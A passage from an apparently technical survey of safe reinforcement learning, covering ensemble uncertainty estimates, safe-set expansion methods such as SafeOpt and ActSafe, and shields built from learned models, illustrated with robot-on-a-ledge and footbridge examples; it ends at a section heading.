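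The model-based agent without safety measures earned the highest return on both tasks. The safety requirement may explain part of the gap, but on the walking robot Eisele and colleagues also see a limit of their method. Their agent reached a good return early and then stopped improving, which suggests that the region it had learned well grew too slowly in the 17-dimensional state space.

### When the estimate is wrong

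All these methods depend on an uncertainty estimate that is high wherever the model is wrong. An ensemble's estimate can be low there, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. After ten safe crossings of the second ledge, all five networks may predict that the robot never falls. Their disagreement is then close to zero, although the true risk could be 26%. Resampling the data doesn't help, because every resample also contains only safe crossings.

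In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) measured how well an ensemble's disagreement matched its actual errors in RWM-U, a model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot and subtracts the disagreement from the reward during training. The disagreement ranked predictions well from most to least reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 simulated steps (1 would be a perfect ranking), but it was far too small as an estimate of the size of the errors. If it were a correct standard deviation of normally distributed errors, 68% of errors would be smaller than the disagreement. The actual figure was 16% after one step and 4.6% after 100.

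Singh traced this to several causes:

- The five networks share most of their structure. For each network, 89% of the parameters are identical to those of the others, which limits how much they can disagree.
- After each simulated step, the program feeds the average prediction back to all five networks, so their differences can't build up. When each network continued from its own predictions, the figure at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Entirely separate networks, which Singh trained on the same dataset, reached 48% to 60%.
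- Some errors come from the form of the model itself, and disagreement between networks of the same form can't reveal them.

The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty failed too. The expected training loss is (μ − y)² + σ², where y is the correct answer, so the networks can always reduce it by predicting a smaller σ, no matter how random the environment is.

A larger penalty can correct a spread that is always too small by the same factor, but here the factor grew from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. Singh tried a separate correction for each number of steps. This brought the share of errors within one spread close to its 68% target, but at 100 steps only 84% were within two spreads, instead of 95%, because very large errors, which matter most for safety, were too common. A correct ranking is enough to choose the more predictable of two plans, but not to decide whether a plan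 stays within a budget. Singh studied one robot and trained no policy, so the effect on safety is unknown.

Models that learn from images can fail in a different way. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested the type of model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of algorithms, on four simulated control tasks. When the model simulated ahead from an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first, as it should be. Within 50 steps it fell to the level for familiar states, while the simulation kept diverging from the real environment. The simulation had drifted towards familiar states that the real robot would not have reached. The model also overestimated rewards. CERL uses the same type of model, so it could have the same problem, though the paper tested neither CERL nor predictions of safety costs.

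Small errors also add up over long plans. A common response is to simulate only a few steps, but a short plan can miss a later danger, as the three-step shield did on the ledge. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead end a simulation when it enters a region where the model is uncertain, or when the accumulated uncertainty passes a limit. Training models on their own multi-step predictions also helps. In Singh's tests, models trained this way had about one sixth the error at 368 steps that models trained only on single steps had.

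Uncertainty estimates can also be too high. One common simulation method picks a random network from the ensemble at each step. Frauenknecht and colleagues show that this turns the networks' disagreement into extra noise, so the environment looks much more random than it is. A planner would then be too cautious.

### Choosing how cautious to be

The caution coefficient β sets how much the agent allows for uncertainty. Suppose the robot has fallen on 5 of 100 crossings of a ledge. It estimates a 5% risk of falling, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and plans as if the risk were 5% plus β standard errors. The budget is again 2%. The returns in the table assume that the true risk is 5%, and the chances of exceeding the budget assume normally distributed errors.

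| β | Assumed risk | Trips by the ledge | Chance of exceeding the budget | Return | Return after 10,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 40% | 50% | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 7.2% | 28% | 16% | 11.39 | 11.92 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 21% | 2% | 11.06 | 11.84 |
| 3 | 11.6% | 17% | 0.1% | 10.86 | 11.77 |

The method causes the loss compared with 12, and most of that loss disappears with more data. But a bad uncertainty estimate removes the protection. If the estimated spread is 6.6 times too small, β = 2 protects the robot only as well as β = 0.3 should, and the chance of exceeding the budget rises from 2% to about 38%.

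The number of models in an ensemble has a similar effect, because the worst of many models is usually worse than the worst of a few. Vignola and colleagues found that five networks were enough to keep their Cartpole agent safe. Larger ensembles kept it further below the limit but slightly reduced its performance.

### Why planning can still save data

Caution can slow learning by keeping the agent away from places where it would learn the most. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes this as a basic conflict, because an accurate model requires data from potentially unsafe states. If the robot tolerates no risk and never crosses the second ledge, it will never find out whether the ledge is safe. Some methods try to solve this problem by gradually expanding the set of behaviour known to be safe.

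Vignola and colleagues' agent chooses the plan with the highest predicted return among the safe plans that pass through at least a minimum amount of epistemic uncertainty. If the best safe plan already meets that minimum, the rule changes nothing. On a pendulum swing-up task, this agent found a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that spent the first three or five episodes only exploring.

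Model-based agents can be somewhat cautious because they can reuse each real step in many simulations. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a self-balancing one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. The robot's simulations stopped where its model was too uncertain.

As with shields, the information an agent starts with also matters. The race car started with 25,000 time steps of data, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second, and collecting that data required a safe policy.

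## Exploring outward from what is already known to be safe

To find out whether an action is safe, an agent may have to take it. Suppose the robot from the ledge example has never crossed the ledge, and its designer wants evidence, at 95% confidence, that the risk of a fall is below 5%. The robot must cross 59 times without falling, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

The test is dangerous even on a ledge that meets the standard. With a true risk of 1% per crossing, the robot has only a 55% chance of completing all 59 crossings. If the designer also wants at most a 5% chance of any fall during the test, the true risk has to be below 0.09% per crossing, which is less than a fiftieth of the lowest limit the test can establish.

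### Evidence from safer places

The standard solution is to gather data where it is safe and assume that similar situations have similar results. For example, the robot could walk 59 times along a painted strip of floor as wide as the ledge. If it never steps off the strip, this provides the same evidence without risking a fall, provided the robot walks the same way on the ledge as on the floor.

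In safe-set expansion, the agent starts with a policy known to be safe, certifies similar policies, collects data with them, and repeats the process to certify more. Suppose a robot carries parcels across a 12-metre footbridge and picks a constant speed for each trip, up to 3 m/s. Each trip earns 20 points, minus 1 point for every second it takes. The bridge must never sway by more than 10 cm. An engineer knows that 0.5 m/s is safe, and that changing the speed by 1 m/s changes the sway by at most 20 cm. This limit on how much the sway can change per unit of speed is called a Lipschitz constant.

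At 0.5 m/s, the robot measures a sway of 4 cm, which is 6 cm below the limit. If sway increases by at most 20 cm for each additional 1 m/s, the robot can go 6/20 = 0.3 m/s faster without exceeding the limit.

| Fastest speed tried | Measured sway | Fastest speed now certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m/s | 4.0 cm | 0.80 m/s |
| 0.80 m/s | 7.6 cm | 0.92 m/s |
| 0.92 m/s | 9.0 cm | 0.97 m/s |

The steps shrink as the sway approaches its limit, which it reaches at 1 m/s. Measurement error shrinks them too. If the first reading could be wrong by 2 cm, the robot has to assume a sway of 6 cm and can certify only 0.7 m/s. More crossings at 0.5 m/s would reduce the error and let the robot certify higher speeds that it has not yet tried.

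### Actions that cannot be undone

A state can be harmless in itself but impossible for the agent to leave. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually recover from any mistake. But a helicopter that has crashed can't take off again, and most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much.

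Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe if the agent could return home with at least a chosen probability, such as 98%, whenever someone recalls it. A single return plan has to achieve this across all the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose a rover can slide into a valley with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit. If the rover can't tell the exits apart, it has only a 50% chance of getting home, even though a way home certainly exists.

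They prove that deciding whether any safe policy of this kind exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute, which keeps the guarantee but may reject some safe routes.

In a test of the method with terrain data from Mars, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area for 15,000 steps. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain, measured by the drop in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

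| Required chance of being able to return | Drop in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so rovers with even the strictest requirement explored more. Among the safe rovers, though, more caution meant less exploration. A rover that judged safety by the average of the possible terrains did as badly as one with no requirement, even with a 98% threshold.

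### From controller settings to learned dynamics

In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, which optimises a few numbers, such as the settings of a robot's controller. It tries a setting, measures the result and uses a Gaussian process to predict the results of similar settings. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) explains how it chooses the next experiment. SafeOpt picks the setting with the most uncertain result among the safe settings that might either beat the best one so far or show that more settings are safe.

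An agent in an MDP can't jump directly to a state to test it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore uses this kind of expansion while also addressing Moldovan and Abbeel's concern about getting stuck. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to stochastic environments.

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements, whose update time doesn't grow with the amount of data. On Martian terrain, its exploration phase took 0.79 seconds and had no violations, compared with 10.73 seconds and one violation for a Gaussian-process method. The new method expands the safe region more cautiously, so it needs more steps in the environment.

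Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified nearly three times as many safe states as the older method, but this comparison is doubtful. Their count of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 cells in the 40 × 40 grid. The older method also had a rule for stopping expansion early when the best policy didn't seem to need a larger safe set.

These methods keep an explicit record of which settings or states are safe. This becomes impractical for a neural-network policy, which can have hundreds of thousands of parameters.

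### How ActSafe expands its safe set

ActSafe judges whole policies with a learned dynamics model. In theory, As and colleagues keep a set of plausible models, which contains every dynamics function that has stayed within the confidence bounds in all episodes so far. The pessimistic cost P(π′) is the highest expected cost that any plausible model gives for policy π′. A new policy π joins the safe set if the set already contains some π′ with

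P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

Here d is the cost budget, and D is an upper bound on how much more π can cost than π′, given how much their actions differ. The same reasoning applies to the footbridge robot, which added the largest possible change in sway to the sway it had measured.

Learning has two phases:

1. **Expansion.** For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the reward. It runs the safe policy that it expects to pass through the most uncertainty. The new data rule out some models, so pessimistic costs fall and more policies join the safe set.
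2. **Exploitation.** The agent looks for the safe policy with the highest return.

The first phase is necessary because the data needed to certify the best policy may come from policies that earn little reward. An agent that only pursued reward would have no reason to run those policies.

The theory assumes that the designer knows at least one safe policy at the start. The dynamics and the cost must have known Lipschitz constants, the noise must be Gaussian, and the usual conditions for a Gaussian process's confidence bounds must hold.

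### The theorem and its price

Under these assumptions, ActSafe stays within its expected-cost budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is by induction. If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, π′ has an expected cost of at most P(π′). The new policy's expected cost is at most D higher, so it is also within budget.

The second part of the theorem concerns the return. Consider all the policies that an agent could certify in H rounds of expansion if it knew the dynamics to precision ε. After n* episodes, ActSafe's return is at most ε below the best of these. The required number n* is the smallest that satisfies

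n* / (I β⁴) ≥ constant × (H + 1) T⁶ / ε²

T is the number of steps in an episode, I measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics, and β sets the width of the confidence bounds. The theorem shows that a finite number of episodes is enough, but T⁶ is a trillion with 100 steps per episode, so the bound is little help in estimating how many episodes a real robot would need.

The distance D is also very strict. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1. According to D, a policy whose actions differ from a safe policy's by only 0.0001 at every step could cost about 10 more over the episode.

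As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement for continuous states and actions. Their practical version drops D and accepts any policy whose pessimistic cost is within budget. For image-based tasks, it estimates that cost by adding a multiple of an ensemble's disagreement, and the designer has to tune the multiplier. The theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

### What the experiments found

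The tests closest to the theory used Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost, then used its model to swing the pendulum or pole upright. A version without pessimism broke the safety limits, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm that ignores safety, but both reached higher rewards than ActSafe.

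As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on Safety Gym tasks with camera images, using a safety budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode and 5 million training steps. ActSafe exceeded the budget far less than CPO and two other methods. Its return was slightly below that of LAMBDA, the best of those three. However, every method first collected data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for violations. That is 4% of the training, or 200 full episodes, during which a real robot could do a lot of damage.

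In another pole-swinging task, with rare rewards, the safety constraint made exploration more efficient. ActSafe learned the task after 1 million steps of exploration. OPAX failed after 1 million and succeeded after 1.25 million, probably because it spent some of its steps in unsafe states irrelevant to the task.

Exploring without regard to reward can still waste data. Wendl and colleagues criticise ActSafe because its returns can be arbitrarily poor during the expansion phase. SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the task reward, so it expands its safe set while learning the task. Vignola and colleagues' method also pursues reward throughout, and it stops exploring when no safe policy would reach the minimum uncertainty it requires.

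### A better policy beyond a gap

ActSafe's theorem compares its policy only with policies it can reach from the starting set. A better safe policy may lie outside that range.

Suppose the footbridge sways most at 1.5 m/s, when the robot's steps match its natural rhythm, and is steadier at higher speeds.

| Speed | Sway | Safe? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 4 cm | Yes | −4 |
| 1 m/s | 10 cm | Yes, at the limit | 8 |
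| 1.5 m/s | 20 cm | No | 12 |
| 3 m/s | 3 cm | Yes | 16 |

The best speed is 3 m/s with or without the safety requirement, so the requirement doesn't lower the best possible return. But a robot that starts at 0.5 m/s and expands its safe set step by step never gets past 1 m/s. Its return never exceeds 8, half of what it could safely achieve.

More data from slow crossings would not help. A second bridge could sway exactly like the first up to 1.5 m/s but keep swaying by 20 cm at every higher speed. Safe crossings produce the same data on both bridges, so a robot that tries 3 m/s on the first would also try it on the second and cause a violation. Any algorithm that starts with the same knowledge and must avoid violations on both bridges during training therefore has to give up the extra 8 points on the first.

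*BOATS* (2024) gives an example in which SafeOpt misses the best safe setting. The safe settings formed two separate intervals, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best setting was 14. SafeOpt started in the first interval and safely found the best setting there, but never reached 14.

Researchers generally build this limit into their guarantees. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that SafeOpt gets close to the best value within the safely reachable set, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that this is the most one can hope for when exploration must stay in the safe set. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a near-optimal return only among policies connected to the starting set. They add that the safety margin can itself create a gap. If the footbridge's sway peaked at 9.8 cm, every speed would be safe, but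 a robot that kept a margin of half a centimetre would still get stuck below the peak.

Whether the agent can get past a gap also depends on what it may assume. With only a Lipschitz constant, the robot learns nothing useful about 3 m/s from slow crossings. If it knew the equation for the bridge's vibrations, it might estimate the unknown quantities from slow crossings and calculate that 3 m/s is safe. ActSafe's practical version could then accept that speed directly, because it no longer requires a similar policy that is already safe. But if the equation were wrong, the robot would discover the error only by damaging the bridge.

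### Ways across the gap

Other ways across also rely on information that the agent can't collect safely by itself.

A simulated robot can try every speed, but to certify 3 m/s as safe, the designer must know that the simulator's error at that speed is small enough. If the simulator predicts a sway of 3 cm, the real sway can be at most 7 cm larger. As and colleagues trained ActSafe for 300,000 steps in one simulation and then changed the motor and the floor's damping to imitate the move to a real robot. Without pessimism and a log-barrier, ActSafe did not always stay safe after the change. Pessimism sometimes lowered its reward.

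A recorded demonstration of one safe crossing at 3 m/s would give the robot a second starting point. If the bridge swayed 3 cm during that crossing, the robot could immediately certify all speeds down to 2.65 m/s. This assumes that the robot affects the bridge in the same way as the demonstrator. Someone also had to make that first crossing, so the demonstration may only have shifted the risk to an earlier time or another person.

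*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends SafeOpt by letting a robot try policies that might be unsafe and switch to a backup policy if danger approaches. The robot first explores around its starting policy, then learns which states its backup policies can recover from, and only then searches further away. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the method finds the best safe policy overall, even if unsafe policies lie between it and the starting policy. They tested the method on a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm.

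This works only if the robot can detect the danger early enough for the backup policy to prevent it. On the footbridge, the robot could try 3 m/s and brake if the bridge began to sway too much. But braking takes it through 1.5 m/s, so it would have to slow to below that speed before the vibrations could build up.

SOOPER's guarantee also compares it with the best safe policy overall. Wendl and colleagues prove that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. They assume that, from every state, the policy the designer supplies at the start has an expected future cost no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is a strong assumption, but it means the starting policy can take over anywhere along the best route, which rules out the kind of gap that traps the footbridge robot. In five runs on a real race car, SOOPER started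 with a policy from a simulator and, on average, roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within the cost budget.

Both SOOPER and Vignola and colleagues' method learn in episodes, and after each one someone or something returns the robot to a starting state. Nobody could do this for a rover stuck in a crater on Mars, and both papers list learning without resets as an open problem.

**Human advice.** An engineer who understands the footbridge could tell the robot that 3 m/s is safe. The robot's safety then depends on whether the engineer is right about this particular bridge and robot. An engineer who is unsure could instead permit a single trial at 3 m/s. If it succeeds, the robot earns 8 more points on every later trip, but the trial risks a violation during training.

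## Shields built from models learned during training

A designer who knows every risk in the environment can build a shield before training starts. Usually nobody knows them all, so the shield has to rely on a model learned from data. Such a shield may permit a dangerous action because the data happened to make it look safe, or block a harmless one because there is too little data to show that it is safe.

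Early methods accepted the risk that the shield would permit a harmful action. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learns a finite-state model from the agent's experience and regularly rebuilds the shield from it. The program merges similar situations, so the shield can block an action the agent has never tried if it resembles one that ended badly. But the shield permits actions unlike anything in the data, because otherwise the agent could not explore. It greatly reduced harmful events during training but could not rule them out. Heck and colleagues note that provable safety requires a formal guarantee of the learned model's accuracy.

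### How many crossings it takes to permit a ledge

Suppose a shield permits a ledge if the risk of falling is at most 5%. A sound ledge has a true risk of 2% and a crumbling one 10%. With the usual rewards, the sound ledge returns 15.6, the crumbling one 14 and the detour 10. An agent that maximises return would take either ledge over the detour, but the 5% limit allows only the sound one.

The shield can estimate the risk of a fall only from past crossings. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the share of crossings that ended in a fall. A more cautious estimate is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest risk that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few falls. For k falls in N crossings, this bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

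| Ledge | Crossings | Falls | Estimate | Upper bound | Shield using the estimate | Shield using the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% | Permits | Blocks |
| Sound | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | Permits | Blocks |
| Sound | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% | Permits | Permits |
| Crumbling | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 21.6% | Permits | Blocks |
| Crumbling | 60 | 6 | 10.0% | 18.8% | Blocks | Blocks |
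| Crumbling | 300 | 30 | 10.0% | 13.3% | Blocks | Blocks |

The shield with a margin still blocks the sound ledge after 60 crossings, and the robot therefore loses 5.6 points per trip. The requirement allows this ledge, so the method causes the whole loss. The shield without a margin avoids that loss but permits the crumbling ledge after 20 crossings. This can easily happen, because the chance of at most one fall in 20 crossings of that ledge is 39%.

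A shield with a risk budget gives up less return because it can permit a ledge on some trips. With a limit of 5% and a bound of 13.9%, the robot may take the sound ledge on 36% of trips. This share rises to 65% after 60 crossings and 100% after 300, and the robot's return rises from 12.0 to 13.7 and then to 15.6.

### Robust shields from interval estimates

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield of this budgeted kind in three steps:

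1. A simulator supplies samples of every action in every state of the safety model. From these, a program computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability.
2. The program computes the lowest achievable risk from each state, much as for an ordinary probabilistic shield, but assumes that an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals.
3. The agent trains with an overall risk limit p as its budget. It divides the budget among the possible next states, as with a shield for known probabilities, but the average must stay within the present budget even under the adversary's choices.

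If every true probability lies inside its interval, no policy that follows the shield has a risk above p, during training or afterwards. To make this hold with 95% confidence, the program divides the remaining 5% chance of error among all the intervals. With 1,000 transitions, the robot would need 207 crossings without a fall to bring the upper bound below 5%, compared with 59 if it were estimating only one risk.

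Samples alone can never show that a fall is impossible. After 300 safe walks along the detour, the upper bound on the probability of a fall is still 1%. A learned shield therefore needs further information to rule out a risk completely, such as a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. The experiments included shields with each of these two kinds of information.

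A further theorem limits how much return the learned model can cost. Without discounting, and if the program computes the worst-case risks exactly, the loss is at most

2B · ηH / (κ + ηH)

B is the largest possible return in absolute value, η is the largest error in the learned probabilities, H is the longest expected time until a run either fails or can no longer fail, and κ is how far below the risk limit the safest policy stays in the worst case. For the sound ledge after 300 crossings, B is 16, η is about 0.019, H is 10 and κ is 0.05. The formula then allows a loss of 25 points, although the shield already permits the ledge and the real loss is zero. The theorem shows that the loss vanishes as data accumulate, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much data is enough.

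Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Agents with shields built from maximum-likelihood estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. Agents with robust shields met that level, earning less when data were scarce and nearly as much as with a shield built from the true probabilities when data were plentiful. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the probability intervals so wide that the program could not build a robust shield.

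The safety evaluation used only 45 episodes, 15 in each of three runs. One task required 99% safety, but a policy that failed in 3% of episodes would have a 25% chance of showing no failures in 45. Sampling for Pac-Man required at least 92 million simulated steps, because the reduced model has 4,624 states and each state-action pair needs 20,000 samples. The guarantee covers the real environment only if the simulator has the same probabilities.

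### Re-estimating the shield during training

A real robot can't be placed in every state thousands of times. Brorholt and colleagues therefore collect data only from the agent's own training, which always starts from the same state. The designer specifies which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, the program estimates the probabilities from all the data so far and builds a new shield. Between updates, a Q-learning agent takes the best permitted action on 95% of steps and picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on the other 5%.

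At first every action looks dangerous, so the shield permits only those that look least dangerous. Without some unshielded actions, the agent would never try the others and so would learn nothing about them. Suppose the robot ignores the shield and acts at random on 5% of its visits to the fork, picking the ledge half of those times. It then needs 12,000 trips to collect 300 crossings, with about six falls if the ledge is sound and thirty if it is crumbling.

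In experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, an agent whose random actions were limited to permitted ones stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route. It missed better routes in two of the five tasks: getting an ant past a predator and visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. But letting random actions bypass the shield gives up any firm guarantee during training, because the agent has a 99.4% chance of acting without the shield at least once in a 100-step episode.

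They also varied how often the program updated the shield. Each entry below gives the final policy's average return over 100 training runs, followed by its chance of an unsafe episode.

| Episodes between updates | Ant and predator | Sinkholes | Gravity well | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.7 (9.7%) | 78.7 (5.4%) | −2.3 (0.0%) | 14.9 (12.9%) |
| 500 | −10.5 (11.0%) | 84.8 (4.1%) | 3.0 (1.9%) | 15.0 (10.5%) |
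| 1,000 | 5.3 (4.5%) | 57.1 (3.6%) | 8.3 (3.9%) | 14.9 (8.3%) |
| 2,000 | 6.1 (4.0%) | 57.9 (3.6%) | 12.9 (8.2%) | 14.7 (7.0%) |

No single update frequency was best for every task. Frequent updates helped in the sinkhole task but did badly in the ant and gravity well tasks, possibly because an early update uses little data and can keep the agent on the first route that looks acceptable. Brorholt and colleagues describe this effect in the aircraft task, where the agent must avoid another plane. States the agent visited often had narrow intervals, so they looked safer than states it had rarely visited. The cautious shield then kept the agent on a mediocre route even if a safer one existed. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's threshold of 5%.

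The gravity task gives a rough idea of how much return is lost when the shield has to be learned. The agent without a shield had a return of 30.4, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. A shield with the true probabilities lowered the return to 19.9 and the unsafe share to 4.5%. With the learned shield the return was 8.3, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the return by about as much as shielding itself had.

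The default estimator updates its intervals gradually and has no statistical guarantee. An alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality has one, but its intervals are wide for rare events. After six falls in 300 crossings, its upper limit for a single risk would be 9.1% instead of 3.9%, so the shield would still block the sound ledge.

A single estimate without an interval can still be cautious. The version Brorholt and colleagues tested starts as if the robot had already crossed 18 times and fallen nine times. For the sound ledge in the first table, it gives risks of 23.7%, 12.8% and 4.7%, each higher than the Clopper–Pearson bound. This may be why the ant using this estimate hardly left its starting area.

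### Recovery with a Gaussian-process model

Counting transitions doesn't work when positions and speeds vary continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses Gaussian processes to predict the next state with a margin of error. The designer supplies a backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system forever.

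As in other predictive filters, the program checks each action together with a backup plan, here 20 steps long by default. Each predicted state is an ellipsoid that is larger where the model has less data or the system is noisier. The shield permits the action only if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the backup controller's region.

The risks of each step add up as in *RECREG*. With a 0.01% risk per step, a 200-step episode should stay safe with probability at least 98%. Computing the ellipsoids directly avoids the roughly 46,000 simulated runs per action that a check by random sampling would need at this level of risk.

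The proof assumes smooth dynamics, model errors within the predicted margins and predictions that follow a normal distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last assumption and consider most deviations negligible. But in one obstacle task, the predictions failed the test at 13 of 21 time steps, including every step from the twelfth onwards. The ellipsoid's size also comes from the formula for a single variable, so in a pole-balancing task with four variables, an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.99% of a normal distribution contains only a little over 99%. The error is smaller where the limits apply to one variable at a time.

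The experiments covered ten tasks with five runs each. The table shows three of the tasks, with the share of safe episodes at the end of training in brackets. DMPS, the shield that replaces the backup action with a short plan, had a perfect model and no noise.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a moving cart | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
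| Car in a valley | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Route past an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |

In the first row, CPO's final policy reached the 98% that the shield's theorem guarantees, with five times the shield's return. If the designer needed only 98%, most of the shield's lost return was due to the shielding method rather than the safety requirement. However, CPO does not guarantee 98% during training.

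In a simpler pole-balancing task, the shielded agent learned more than ten times faster than CPO and Lagrangian PPO. Part of this advantage came from the information it started with. The researchers computed its backup controllers from the equations of motion, which the agent was not given, and the program also began with random experience. Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes were accurate, so the guarantee does not hold at that stage.

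A poor backup region can make the shield useless for learning. With a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The backup controller kept it upright for the full 1,000 steps and earned 1,000 points.

### Using the learned model only to choose among safe actions

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, the designer supplies a safety model and a controller that always has a safe action. The learned model only helps the agent choose among safe actions and does not affect which actions count as safe.

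The method builds on Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also practises in a learned model. If the agent's plan is unsafe within the next N steps, the program does the following:

1. It copies the Q-values of all states the agent could reach within N + 1 steps.
2. It simulates actions in these states, replaces unsafe ones as the shield would, and updates the copy with the results.
3. The agent picks its next action from the updated copy, usually the best one. The shield checks that action before the agent carries it out.

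In the earlier example, a filter added only after training held the robot at the fork, for a return of −30. With this method, the simulated steps would show that trying the ledge only wastes time, so the robot would take the detour, whose value it had learned in training, for a return of about 10.

If the agent starts in a state the controller can handle, it never violates the safety rule, however bad the learned model is. A bad model can only lower the return. The method finds the best safe route only if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state, and the environment doesn't change.

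In one test, an agent trained on an open grid met new obstacles. It got stuck with a shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", and also with the predictive shield at N = 0. With N = 1 it reached the goal in 6% more steps than necessary, and with N = 2 in 5% more, but computing time rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. In a second grid, a closed gate opened at the third time step. The "stop" shield did best there because stopping in front of the gate happened to be the right choice.

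### Learning while the shield changes

Suppose a shield blocks the sound ledge and sends the robot on the detour whenever the robot proposes the ledge. The robot learns that proposing the ledge is worth 10. After 300 crossings the shield permits the ledge, and the same proposal is now worth 15.6. This change breaks the condition behind the convergence proofs, which is that the same proposal always has the same probability of each result. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot needs about 29 crossings on the ledge to remove 95% of the error in its estimate, and it makes them only if it tries the ledge again.

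Oh and colleagues recommend learning the filter once and then keeping it fixed. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this by finishing all their sampling before training starts. The agent then faces an ordinary decision process, but an overcautious shield cannot become more permissive in response to what the agent experiences during training.

Brorholt and colleagues do not prove convergence for their changing shield. In three of their five tasks, the reward dropped after the first update because, they write, the agent "effectively experiences a different environment". The reward recovered as the policy adapted.

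Goodall and Belardinelli train the policy without the shield, on short simulated runs in the Gaussian-process model. Changing the shield therefore doesn't affect the results of simulated actions, although the model still changes as data arrive. They prove a bound on safety but don't prove that the return converges. The policy remained unsafe without the shield.

The Dyna-Q method avoids outdated values by discarding its copy after every step and computing a new one when needed. In the gate test, the agent first set off on a longer route. When the gate opened, it turned back and reached the goal four steps sooner than an agent retrained in the new environment.

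## How many samples a strict safety requirement demands

A shield built from data lowers return until there is enough data. Some of that data is needed because of the method, but some is needed because of the safety requirement itself, whatever the algorithm. Theorists study this second part in CMDPs by proving upper bounds, which are numbers of samples with which some algorithm succeeds, and lower bounds, which are numbers below which every algorithm fails on at least one problem.

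### Relaxed and strict feasibility

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) distinguishes two goals. Both require the final policy's return to be within ε of the best return of any policy that meets the cost budget d.

- **Relaxed feasibility:** the policy's expected cost may exceed the budget by up to ε.
- **Strict feasibility:** the policy's expected cost must be at most d.

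The algorithm has to reach its goal only with high probability, such as 95%, because unlucky data can mislead any learner. A strict safety requirement still applies to an average, so a robot that satisfies it can fall on some trips.

The difficulty of the strict goal depends on the Slater constant, ζ, which is how far the safest policy's expected cost lies below the budget. In the ledge example, the detour never leads to a fall, so a budget of 0.02 gives ζ = 0.02. If the detour had a 1.5% risk of a fall, ζ would be 0.005.

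### Results with a simulator

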